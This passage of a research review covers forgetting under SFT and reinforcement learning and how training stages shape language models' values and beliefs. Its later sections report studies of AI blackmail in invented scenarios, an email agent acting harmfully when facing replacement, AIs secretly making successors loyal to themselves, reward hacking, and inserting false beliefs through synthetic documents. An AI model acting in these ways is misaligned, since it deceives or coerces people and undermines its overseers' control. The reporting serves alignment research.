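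Lambert also points out that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems can beat SFT on millions of examples, and takes this as a sign that the ability was already latent. Prompt counts understate how much text reinforcement learning uses, so the comparison is less striking than it looks. Still, Lambert's account fits the evidence better than the original hypothesis does. The 545-byte program supports Lambert's claim that much of the ability comes from pretraining, and the token-mixing experiment shows how much can depend on a few changed choices. The account is harder to test for skills that may be entirely new. Lambert admits that such skills are difficult to identify, and thinks it is often safer to assume that the model encountered them in pretraining.

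## Forgetting: what knowledge and skill each kind of training costs

Training a model on one task can damage its other abilities, because the same weights serve all of them. Researchers call this forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when it is severe. At common settings, SFT damages old skills more than reinforcement learning does, but lower learning rates and smaller batches remove much of the difference. Most of the damage is to the model's ability to write usable answers, with much less to its stored knowledge.

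RLHF can cause forgetting too. After RLHF, OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests of reading comprehension, common sense and translation, a cost that its developers called an alignment tax. Their remedy was to add a term to the RLHF objective:

$$J_{\text{mixed}}(\theta) = J_{\text{RLHF}}(\theta) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{pretraining}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z)\big].$$

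The extra term, weighted by $\gamma$, rewards the model for still predicting ordinary pretraining text. Adding it removed much of the performance loss and worked better than a stronger KL penalty.

Most later experiments use RLVR and start from instruction-tuned models. They measure how much of an existing assistant survives further training, so they are only indirect evidence about what RLHF does to a base model.

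### SFT and reinforcement learning on the same tasks

Most later work responds to a comparison by Shenfeld and colleagues, who also proved the theorem that on-policy training ends at the nearest perfect model. They trained copies of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, some by SFT and others by GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. For SFT on mathematics, they generated up to 16 answers to each problem with DeepSeek R1 and kept one that reached the right result. They then gave every copy six unrelated tests, including MMLU and tests of programming and instruction-following.

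A model can forget less simply by learning less, so Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models, with SFT learning rates from $10^{-5}$ to $9 \times 10^{-5}$ and batches of 16 to 128 examples, and compared the best trade-offs between new skill and old abilities that each method reached. As the new skill improved, old abilities hardly changed with GRPO but fell with SFT, most steeply in mathematics, where even small gains in the new skill came with sharp losses. SFT on chemistry showed the same trade-off in models of 7 and 14 billion parameters.

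*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained on MMLU questions, SFT on answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama raised its MMLU score by 11.1 points but lowered its scores on other tests by an average of 38.5 points. GRPO raised the MMLU score by 14.6 points with no loss on the other tests. When the same model was trained on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, SFT reduced its win rate on a chat benchmark from 41.6% to zero, while GRPO left it at 42.0%. A win rate of zero suggests that the model had stopped writing normal replies, which is a different failure from losing knowledge.

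Both teams attribute the gap to on-policy data. Unlike SFT, GRPO trains the model on its own answers and makes wrong answers less likely as well as making right ones more likely. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these two differences separately on the chemistry task. An on-policy method that used only right answers caused as little forgetting as GRPO, and an off-policy method that also made wrong answers less likely caused about as much as SFT. Chen and colleagues found that removing the KL penalty made little difference to forgetting, except for Llama models trained on instruction-following.

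Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a model on its own correct answers, which it regenerated at the start of each pass through the prompts. This matched the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting, so the model doesn't need to write new answers at every training step. When the starting model wrote all the answers in advance, forgetting was severe.

On-policy training doesn't protect a model in every case. In a simulation with bell curves, Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting as the new task moved further from anything the model already did. On-policy training can also be slow. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compares SFT and reinforcement learning on science questions, using the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and reports that the model learned faster with SFT but lost more of its earlier abilities.

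### KL divergence as a predictor

Shenfeld and colleagues wanted a measure that would predict forgetting without any test of the old skills. Reinforcement learning on language models takes too much compute to repeat thousands of times, so they built a toy problem. They trained a small network on pictures of handwritten digits and of clothing. For a digit, the network only had to name any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct answers for a picture of a 4. They then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing.

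The best predictor of forgetting was $\mathrm{KL}(\text{base}\,\|\,\text{new})$, measured on the digits. A quadratic curve fitted to the results accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$). In the language models, $R^2$ was 0.71. The reverse order, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{base})$, reached 0.93 in the toy network, so the evidence for preferring one order is weak. The size of the weight changes predicted forgetting much less well, with an $R^2$ between 0.34 and 0.58 depending on how the team measured it.

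They also ran SFT on labels chosen to keep the KL as small as possible. For each picture, these labels follow the base network's own distribution with the wrong answers removed, which is the same filtered model that appears in the theory. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In the toy network, then, the target distribution mattered more than the choice between SFT and reinforcement learning.

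The relation is weaker in language models. Chen and colleagues measured the KL divergence in 18 runs and found a correlation with forgetting of 0.52, or a linear $R^2$ of only 0.27. The correlation is low partly because KL values reach the hundreds on Countdown but stay below 50 on MMLU, though taking logarithms of their figures raises it only to about 0.6. GRPO had both the lowest KL and the least forgetting for every model and task. But when the two kinds of SFT are compared with each other, the one with the lower KL forgot more in four of six cases.

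One of those kinds is SFT on correct answers that the starting model wrote in advance. Its ideal target is again the filtered model, which did best in the toy network. Yet training Qwen 2.5 1.5B this way on MMLU lowered its scores on other tasks by an average of 14.0 points with a KL of only 3.0, while GRPO on Countdown lowered them by 0.9 points with a KL of 34.9. The method probably worked better in the toy network because each answer there is one of ten labels, so a few samples describe the distribution well. A language model can answer a question in many ways, and SFT on five sampled texts per prompt can push probability towards those exact texts.

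### SFT with a lower learning rate

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, dispute that SFT causes forgetting because it is off-policy. They argue that developers usually pick the learning rate and batch size that do best on the new task, which can sacrifice much of the model's old ability for a tiny gain. Their main example trains Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the tool-use task from a later paper by Shenfeld and others. The table compares the starting model with two SFT runs.

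| Test | Before SFT | Rate 1 × 10⁻⁵, batch 16 | Rate 5 × 10⁻⁵, batch 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use (new task) | 41.2 | 66.3 | 67.4 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 71.8 | 71.6 | 70.5 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 71.0 | 71.8 | 73.3 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 62.0 | 61.1 | 58.3 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 47.9 | 45.7 | 36.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 64.0 | 61.2 | 47.4 |
| IFEval (instruction-following) | 73.3 | 69.9 | 40.1 |
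| Average of the six old abilities | 65.0 | 63.5 | 54.3 |

The gentler run scored 1.03 points lower than the harsher run on tool use but retained 9.27 points more of the old abilities. The harsher run barely changed the MMLU score but cut the instruction-following score by almost half. In a wider set of runs, scores at the highest learning rate fell by 20 to 49 points on tests that require free-form answers, but by only 3 to 8 points on tests with fixed options. The free-form tests also cover refusals and resistance to jailbreaks, so they don't measure skill alone. Still, these results suggest that harsh SFT mainly disrupts how a model answers and leaves most of its knowledge in place. Chen and colleagues cite earlier findings that a well-chosen prompt or a little retraining can restore lost abilities, which is consistent with this.

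Joshi and colleagues also reran four of the comparisons from *Retaining by Doing*. In each cell below, the first number is the change on the new task and the second is the average change on five other tests.

| Model and new task | SFT, original settings | SFT, gentler settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
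| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

Gentler SFT matched GRPO on MMLU in the larger model, with no loss of old ability. The comparison excludes Countdown because the released example answers contain no reasoning. The missing reasoning may also help explain why SFT on Countdown ruined the model's chat replies, since the training taught the model to answer with little more than an equation.

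The original settings are somewhat unclear. Chen and colleagues give a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, but Joshi and colleagues took a rate ten times higher from the released training script. Chen and colleagues also tried a lower rate for SFT on a model's own answers. The model forgot less but never reached the same accuracy, even after ten passes through the data. Batch size may explain part of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues used batches of 128 on MMLU, while the gentler run on the same task used 16, so it made eight times as many updates per pass.

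*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) also supports the emphasis on learning rates, describing earlier findings that low rates during SFT partly prevent forgetting. The earlier work also found that models pretrained for longer forget more when trained further, so the amount of forgetting depends on the base model as well as on the SFT.

### How far the claim about reinforcement learning holds

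In these results, on-policy training tolerates a wider range of settings than SFT, and on some tasks it reaches gains that SFT can't reach without forgetting more. The results contradict the stronger claim that SFT forgets because it learns from answers the model didn't generate.

GRPO kept more old ability than gentler SFT in both tests of the 1-billion-parameter model. The reruns are also slightly biased towards SFT, because Joshi and colleagues chose the SFT settings with retention in mind and ran GRPO with only one configuration for each model and task. Shenfeld and colleagues' original sweep included a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ with batches of 16, the combination that worked well for tool use in the 7-billion-parameter model. GRPO still came out ahead in that sweep, so careless SFT settings can't fully explain Shenfeld and colleagues' result.

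Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) is an on-policy method that learns from example answers. One copy of the model, the teacher, is given the example. The copy being trained writes its own answer without the example, and each update moves its token probabilities towards the teacher's. Joshi and colleagues compared SDFT with SFT, limiting each to an average loss of three points on old abilities. The two methods gained about the same on chemistry and tool use, but on American bar exam questions SDFT gained 18.5 points and SFT gained 7.3. Despite being on-policy, SDFT also caused severe forgetting when the learning rate was too high.

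It may seem odd that training on correct answers can make a model wrong about something it already knew. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, prove that this can happen through style alone. They study a simple classifier with two possible meanings and several wordings for each. The score of wording $a$ on prompt $x$ splits into two parts,

$$\text{score}_a(x) = m_{c(a)}(x) + s_a(x),$$

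where $m$ depends only on the meaning $c(a)$ and $s$ on the particular wording. SFT and reinforcement learning push the meaning part in the same direction. SFT also raises the style part for whichever wording the teacher prefers, while the reward takes no account of wording.

The classifier outputs the wording with the highest score, so a large enough shift in style can change the meaning of its answer. Suppose the right meaning leads by 1.0 on an old prompt, and SFT on a new task adds 1.5 to a favoured wording of the wrong meaning and 0.3 to a favoured wording of the right one. The wrong meaning now leads by 0.2, even though every example answer was correct.

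Liang and colleagues show that reinforcement learning keeps its perfect accuracy in this setting if the classifier starts with no preference between wordings. This condition matters because, in the equation from Sinha and colleagues, two right answers stay equally likely only if they start that way. Otherwise, the lead of one over the other grows. Real language models start with many preferences about wording, so reinforcement learning could strengthen them. The proof shows that fitting a style is enough to cause forgetting, but not how much of the forgetting in large models comes from it.

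### Released models, one question at a time

In controlled experiments, researchers train small models on one narrow task, which isn't how developers build products. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared released models before and after a stage of training, covering nearly 30 such pairs and about 100 sub-benchmarks.

They counted individual questions because averages can hide losses. If a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly both before and after training, it may have kept the same 700, or it may have lost 100 and gained 100 others. Knowing one American president doesn't make up for forgetting another. Harmon and colleagues define forgetting as the share of questions that go from right to wrong, and backward transfer as the share that go from wrong to right:

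$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[\text{right before, wrong after}], \qquad BT = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[\text{wrong before, right after}].$$

Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions inflate both figures. With $k$ options and accuracies $a_{\text{pre}}$ and $a_{\text{post}}$, the team estimates the forgetting due to chance as

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}})$$

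and subtracts it from $F$. The fraction is the share of questions that the model got right by luck before training, and the second factor is the overall error rate afterwards.

This correction is probably too small. Suppose a model scores 80% on four-option questions both before and after training, and its knowledge hasn't changed. It can answer about 73% of the questions from knowledge and guesses the rest. A guess is right the first time and wrong the second with probability $\frac14 \times \frac34$, so about 5% of all questions go from right to wrong by luck. The formula subtracts only 1.3%, because it uses the overall error rate of 20%, when the error rate on guessed questions is 75%. Real forgetting is therefore probably lower than the reported figures.

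The ICLR 2026 version of *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* describes the results as follows.

| Training | Forgetting | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on one field | moderate | low |
| Instruction tuning | minimal | substantial |
| SFT or RL on a base model, for reasoning | minimal | substantial |
| SFT or RL on an instruction-tuned model, little data | small | small |
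| SFT or RL on an instruction-tuned model, more data | mixed | mixed |

Continued pretraining reduces general abilities the most. The examples are Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math, which Alibaba made by training general base models further on code and mathematics. Harmon and colleagues examined the errors and found that part of the loss came from weaker instruction-following. When asked who was president of the United States, a coding model might reply and then continue with code, sometimes with the answer inside the code. Giving the model a few sample questions and answers in the prompt helped.

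The gains after instruction tuning have a similar explanation. The base model could probably have given many of the newly correct answers with a more careful prompt.

For reasoning training, Harmon and colleagues grouped SFT and reinforcement learning together because they saw similar patterns of forgetting and transfer in both. This is only weak evidence against a large difference between the methods in practice, because the models also differ in data, size and developer. One of the worst results in the group came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, whose training included GRPO. It got worse in many subjects, mainly because it followed the prompt poorly and sometimes produced random text in several languages. Intellect-2, also trained with reinforcement learning, showed almost no forgetting but also hardly improved at mathematics.

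With larger amounts of reasoning data, training on a mix of fields seemed to help. The OpenThinker models, which did this, forgot less and gained more than the OpenCodeReasoner models, which trained on code. Some of the OpenCodeReasoner models' losses came from answering with a number when the test asked for an option's letter.

### Changes that knowledge tests miss

A test of facts will miss damage to the way a model answers. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, therefore define forgetting as any harmful drift in what a model can do, what it does by default or how reliably it carries out instructions. Their evaluation suite, also called CapTrack, combines 30 benchmarks, which they ran on seven instruction-tuned Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 4 to 80 billion parameters, before and after further training on legal or medical data. For each field they used SFT on 60,000 examples,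 DPO on 126,000 pairs, or SFT followed by DPO. They didn't test reinforcement learning.

SFT caused the most forgetting. The figures below are for legal training and give the change relative to the starting model's score, averaged over model sizes.

| Ability | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and skills | −4.3% | −11.3% | stable |
| Share of relevant points covered in answers | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
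| Length of answers | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Following instructions | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |

Multilingual performance fell by as much as 29.4%, and Gemma became far more likely to refuse tasks with missing information. Some users would welcome other changes, such as shorter answers. Narrow tests can miss large losses. After legal training, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model's score rose by 0.4% on a harder version of MMLU and its instruction-following improved by 0.7%, but its multilingual performance fell by 16.4%.

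DPO did much less damage than SFT and sometimes repaired damage SFT had done. In the Llama models, adding DPO after SFT reduced the loss in instruction-following from 13.5% to 1.7% and turned the loss of coverage into a gain of 4.8%. But DPO also did some harm of its own, including a drop of about 9% in multilingual performance. All the models were trained with the same settings, which nobody had tuned for retention, so some of the damage from SFT may have been avoidable.

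Model size alone is evidently a poor guide to forgetting, because studies disagree about its effect. Thede and colleagues found no general tendency for larger models to forget less, whereas Harmon and colleagues found that larger models forgot less in most of their comparisons. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which forgetting worsened as models grew from 1 to 7 billion parameters.

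Merging a trained model's weights with those of its starting model reduced forgetting in the CapTrack experiments, but it also weakened the new skill somewhat. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices in place of the full weights, had the same trade-off. Merging helped even less in Harmon and colleagues' experiments, where mixing in a small share of the earlier weights made two of the three models worse. Replacing legal data with general instruction data improved some abilities and harmed others.

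### Replaying old text

The best-supported remedy is replay, which means continuing to train on some of the old data. InstructGPT's developers used it, and it also worked in the continued-pretraining experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues. Replay penalizes the model for losing old abilities, which SFT and continued pretraining otherwise don't do.

*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that replaying pretraining data greatly reduces forgetting in both base and instruction-tuned models. Replay also eases the trade-off in choosing a learning rate, because the models could be trained at a high rate without forgetting much. The exception was models already close to their storage limit, in which new material has to displace old.

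Most pretraining data, including that of models such as Qwen, is secret, but the same work offers a way around this. A language model can generate text that resembles its training data, so a developer can have the model write its own replay data before training it further. This generated text also greatly reduced forgetting. However, it can only protect what the model writes, and rare facts may seldom appear in a sample.

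Replay may even help with the new task. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* cites Kotha and Liang (2026), who found that mixing in general pretraining text made training on the target data up to 2.06 times as data-efficient. The benefit was larger when the original pretraining had included little of the target material.

*The Finetuner's Fallacy* also finds a limit to what replay can do. It compares models that first see text from a specialised field during continued pretraining with models that saw some of that text during the original pretraining. The models with early exposure did better at every level of replay tested.

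## Values, biases and beliefs: which stage of training sets them

The stage at which a model first sees a text can affect its values as well as its knowledge. SFT quickly moves a model's stated opinions towards those in its example answers, while preference training usually changes them less, because the two answers in each pair rarely disagree. The base model still matters, since two base models trained on the same examples end up with different biases. Documents added before post-training can also change what a model learns from post-training. Most of the evidence comes from small models, multiple-choice questions or invented scenarios, and rewording the prompt can shift the results considerably.

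### Cognitive biases: base model or instruction data

Many people prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate, although the two are equally good. Language models show this and other cognitive biases, often more strongly after instruction tuning. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested whether the biases come from the base model or from the instruction data.

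Itzhak and colleagues trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, using LoRA instead of updating all the weights. OLMo-7B normally goes with Tülu 2, a set of conversations, and T5-11B with Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks. The researchers ran each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples, to see how much the scores varied by chance.

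Each bias score compares a model's answers to two versions of a question. To test for anchoring, for example, one version asks how much to allocate to some purpose, and the other first asks whether the amount should exceed 74%. The score is the difference between the answers, scaled to run from −1 to 1. With 32 such scores per model, the team could calculate how far apart any two models were and test which way of grouping them fitted best. They used the silhouette score,

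$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

where $a$ is a model's average distance from the others in its group and $b$ is its average distance from the models in the other group. A score near 1 means that the groups are compact and well separated, and a score near 0 means that they overlap.

| Models grouped by | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|
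| Base model | 1.183 | 1.327 | 0.104 |
| Instruction data | 1.235 | 1.282 | 0.028 |
| Chance | 1.253 | 1.267 | 0.014 |

Grouping the models by base model did significantly better than chance, unlike grouping them by instruction data. When the team compared the models on 6,000 scores for individual scenarios, both groupings beat chance, but grouping by base model still fitted better, at 0.066 against 0.034. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other developers had fully fine-tuned, so the result doesn't depend on LoRA.

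The effect is modest, though. Models with different bases were only 12% further apart than models with the same base. Even with the same base and dataset, the correlation between the team's seed-averaged scores and those of the original fine-tuned models was only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5, so other details of fine-tuning matter too.

The experiment also doesn't show that the biases were already present after pretraining. Itzhak and colleagues give scores from before and after fine-tuning for three biases, and both base models scored close to zero on all three. One of the three is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. After the original fine-tuning, the belief bias score was −0.32 in OLMo and 0.50 in T5. The base model evidently influences which biases appear after fine-tuning, but a base model's score near zero could mean either that the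 bias was hidden or that it wasn't there yet.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, ran a similar crossed experiment on preference training, combining two starting models, two preference datasets and two algorithms (DPO and PPO). Each model chose among eight replies to someone who had, for example, baked a bad cake, and the team estimated how much weight the model gave to being informative and to being kind. These weights shifted most in the first quarter of training, and the choice of starting model appeared to matter more than the dataset or the algorithm. Both starting models were already instruction-tuned, so the differences between them include the effects of their developers' own post-training.

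### Opinions during SFT and preference training

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed models' opinions from one checkpoint to the next. They took 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration, from PRISM, a collection of prompts by people in 75 countries, and used GPT-4o to reword the prompts as questions where needed. Each model answered every question five times in its own words. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgements and agreed with 92%. For each stance $s$, the drift is

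$$M_s = v_{\text{after}}(s) - v_{\text{before}}(s),$$

where $v(s)$ is the average probability of that stance across all answers on the topic.

SFT changed the model's opinions early in training and moved them toward those in the data. Llama 3 3B's share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points after SFT on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, and nearly peaked within the first 9% of training. After SFT on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers written by an OpenAI model, the neutral share rose by only 1 point and the supportive share by 15. Among the examples that touched on the 11 topics, 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. Neither dataset was designed to teach political opinions. In a sample of WildChat's neutral answers, 62% were refusals.

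The team then applied three preference methods to the SFT models. The table gives the changes after training on UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset. Each cell lists the change in support, then the change in neutrality, both in percentage points.

| Method | Abortion | Immigration | Climate action |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | +5 / −5 | +11 / −10 | +20 / −18 |
| DPO | +7 / −13 | +2 / −12 | +1 / −10 |
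| SimPO | +11 / −10 | +18 / −17 | +27 / −24 |

Preference training on ordinary data usually moved opinions less than SFT on WildChat did. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes from preference training minimal, which fits some of the results, but SimPO's 27-point change on climate action is larger than the 15 points of support that Alpaca added on immigration.

They explain the smaller changes by a low "value gap". In UltraFeedback and in HH-RLHF, another widely used dataset, the chosen and rejected answers mostly take the same stance and differ in style. The formula for the RLHF optimum shows why this matters. Adding up the probabilities of all the answers with stance $s$ gives

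$$p^*(s) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{ref}}(s)\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta} \mid s\big].$$

If the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is the same for supportive, neutral and opposing answers, each stance keeps its share of answers, however much the style changes. But if judges prefer full answers to refusals, and refusals count as neutral, the neutral share falls even when no judge considers the opinions expressed. That may be why neutrality drops in all nine cells.

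To test the explanation, the team made a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with two answers that took opposite sides. When the supportive answer was always chosen, DPO raised Llama 3 3B's support for immigration by 53 points and SimPO raised it by 15, while PPO did not raise it. When the opposing answer was chosen, DPO moved the model only partway toward opposition. DPO had a much larger effect here than on UltraFeedback, which is good evidence that the contrast between the paired answers matters.

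The comparison between methods is less convincing. The team ran DPO at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and both PPO and SimPO at $5 \times 10^{-7}$, a twentieth of that. They attribute PPO's stability to its KL penalty, and lowering the penalty did allow more drift, but the low learning rate probably contributed. SFT ran at $2 \times 10^{-5}$, so part of its apparent effect on opinions may also come from its higher learning rate.

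### Which answers shape Gemini

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports a similar pattern in much larger models. It compares the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only pretraining and SFT. Both scored about the same on harmful requests, unnecessary refusals, moral dilemmas and cheating on a programming task. The team doesn't extend the claim to other model families and notes that future Gemini models may differ. The comparison also doesn't show where the behaviour in the SFT answers came from. If an earlier model trained with reinforcement learning wrote some of those answers, SFT could pass its behaviour on to the new model.

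Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* investigates where three Gemini traits come from: doubting that the year is 2026, expressing distress when a user keeps saying it is wrong, and blackmailing someone in an invented scenario. The team trained the base model of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data, changing only the source of the answers. With answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the date confusion and the blackmail remained. With Olmo's original answers, or with answers by the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, both largely disappeared, so pretraining had not set either trait.

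Distress, by contrast, fell when the prompts changed and depended little on the source of the answers. But Gemini's base model still showed more distress than Olmo's after both were trained on the same Olmo data, so the base model seems to contribute to that trait.

Removing the examples that seem responsible for a trait may not remove the trait. Replacing Gemini's answers with Olmo's on the prompts where either model mentioned a date, about 7% of the total, eliminated date confusion. Deleting those prompts instead changed almost nothing. Milder forms of the behaviour elsewhere in the data may have been enough to teach it. Or, with no examples to the contrary, the model may have adopted whatever behaviour fitted the rest of Gemini's manner. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

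### Beliefs from synthetic documents

In synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), another language model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and reports that all assume some claim is true, and the developer trains the model to predict them. SDF uses the same loss as continued pretraining, but on a much smaller scale. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used it in *Believe It or Not* to insert 24 false claims into Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, one at a time. For each claim, they trained on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages, because without the web pages the model brought up the claim in unrelated conversations.

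The researchers tested whether the model would use a claim or merely repeat it. One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Without mentioning the claim, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also told the model that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles, and they had another model argue against the claim for four turns.

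After synthetic document finetuning (SDF), the model used most of the claims in related tasks and usually defended them when challenged. Putting the claim in the prompt worked about as well on the related tasks, but the model tended to abandon the claim when challenged. AlphaEdit, a method that alters selected weights directly, did poorly throughout. Giving a Qwen model up to 1,200 tokens to think critically rarely made it give up a false claim.

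SDF worked less well when a claim contradicted basic knowledge. After training on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, a model used that law to solve physics problems but could still identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text. The model had kept its knowledge from pretraining, and the wording of the question determined whether it used that knowledge or the new claim. Slocum and colleagues started from an instruction-tuned model and tested isolated facts, so their results don't show whether SDF can insert values or how well an inserted belief survives later post-training.

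Fine-tuning on ordinary conversations can also shift a model's beliefs on subjects beyond those in the training data. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes training on liberal and conservative conversations. The political shift was weaker on questions further from the training topics, but it still affected results on a test of gender bias.

### Text about AI before post-training

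The web contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or resist shutdown. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether such text affects how a model behaves when it plays an AI assistant. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens, then midtrained them on 50 billion. One model saw ordinary data, and another saw data with most discussion of AI removed. Two more saw ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents, in which AIs behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

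Each test question describes a short scenario with two possible actions, one of which is misaligned, meaning it goes against what the AI's developers or users want. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The team based the synthetic documents on 2,671 of the questions and kept another 1,503 separate. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

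| Text about AI | Questions used for the documents | Separate questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents on misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect, which carried over to the separate questions. The evidence that bad examples cause bad behaviour is weaker. The extra documents on misaligned AI made no difference on the separate questions, and the model trained on ordinary data was not far from the 50% that random guessing would give when the two actions are tried in both orders.

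All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO. With a system prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest answers, the model trained on ordinary data chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on extra documents about good behaviour. The gap between these two models was 25 points, down from 36 points between their base models. The effect of the documents about misaligned AI did not last, and the model trained on them ended up choosing the misaligned action less often than the model trained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target.

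The documents could also be added late. The team continued pretraining a finished base model on a billion tokens, half of them synthetic documents and half replayed from midtraining. After SFT and DPO, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had seen good examples throughout. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the difference may be noise. The documents covered deception and power-seeking, while the safety examples in SFT and DPO mostly concerned harmful requests, so post-training aimed at the same behaviour might have closed more of the gap. The team didn't test reinforcement learning.

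Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, did test this, on models from Anthropic's Claude family. They trained on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the character and values Anthropic wants the model to have, and on stories about well-behaved AIs. The rate of blackmail in an invented scenario fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a smaller Claude model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning on harmful requests. The direction of such effects depends on the documents. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, report in preliminary work that training on documents that merely discuss Claude's tendency to exploit flaws in a reward can make that behaviour more or less common.

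Training on documents can also change what a model learns from later SFT. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a Llama 3.1 8B base model on documents that explained the same cheese preferences differently, one set by affordability and the other by a liking for American things. Both copies then had identical SFT on conversations that expressed those preferences. Afterwards, the copy trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper art and transport, while the other gave more pro-American answers to political questions. The SFT examples fitted either explanation, and the earlier documents determined which one the model extended to new subjects.

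The same method helped in a more realistic test, in which a model working as an email agent learns that its company may replace it. Documents followed by SFT reduced harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. SFT with worked-out reasoning but no documents reduced them to 48% and 14%, respectively. With up to 80,000 examples, however, SFT with reasoning worked as well in Qwen3-32B as documents followed by SFT, so enough examples can make the documents unnecessary.

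### The methods on one scale

Several of these results are shares of answers or actions, so their changes can at least go in the same unit.

| Training | Measure | Change in percentage points | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on WildChat | neutral answers on immigration | +38 | Bhatia and colleagues |
| SFT on Alpaca | supportive answers on immigration | +15 | Bhatia and colleagues |
| PPO, ordinary pairs | supportive answers on immigration | +11 | Bhatia and colleagues |
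| DPO, ordinary pairs | supportive answers on immigration | +2 | Bhatia and colleagues |
| PPO, pairs with opposite stances | supportive answers on immigration | 0 | Bhatia and colleagues |
| DPO, pairs with opposite stances | supportive answers on immigration | +53 | Bhatia and colleagues |
| Documents throughout pretraining | misaligned choices, base model | −36 | Tice and colleagues |
| The same, then SFT and DPO | misaligned choices, compared with ordinary pretraining | −25 | Tice and colleagues |
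| Documents and stories | blackmail | −46 | Kutasov and colleagues |

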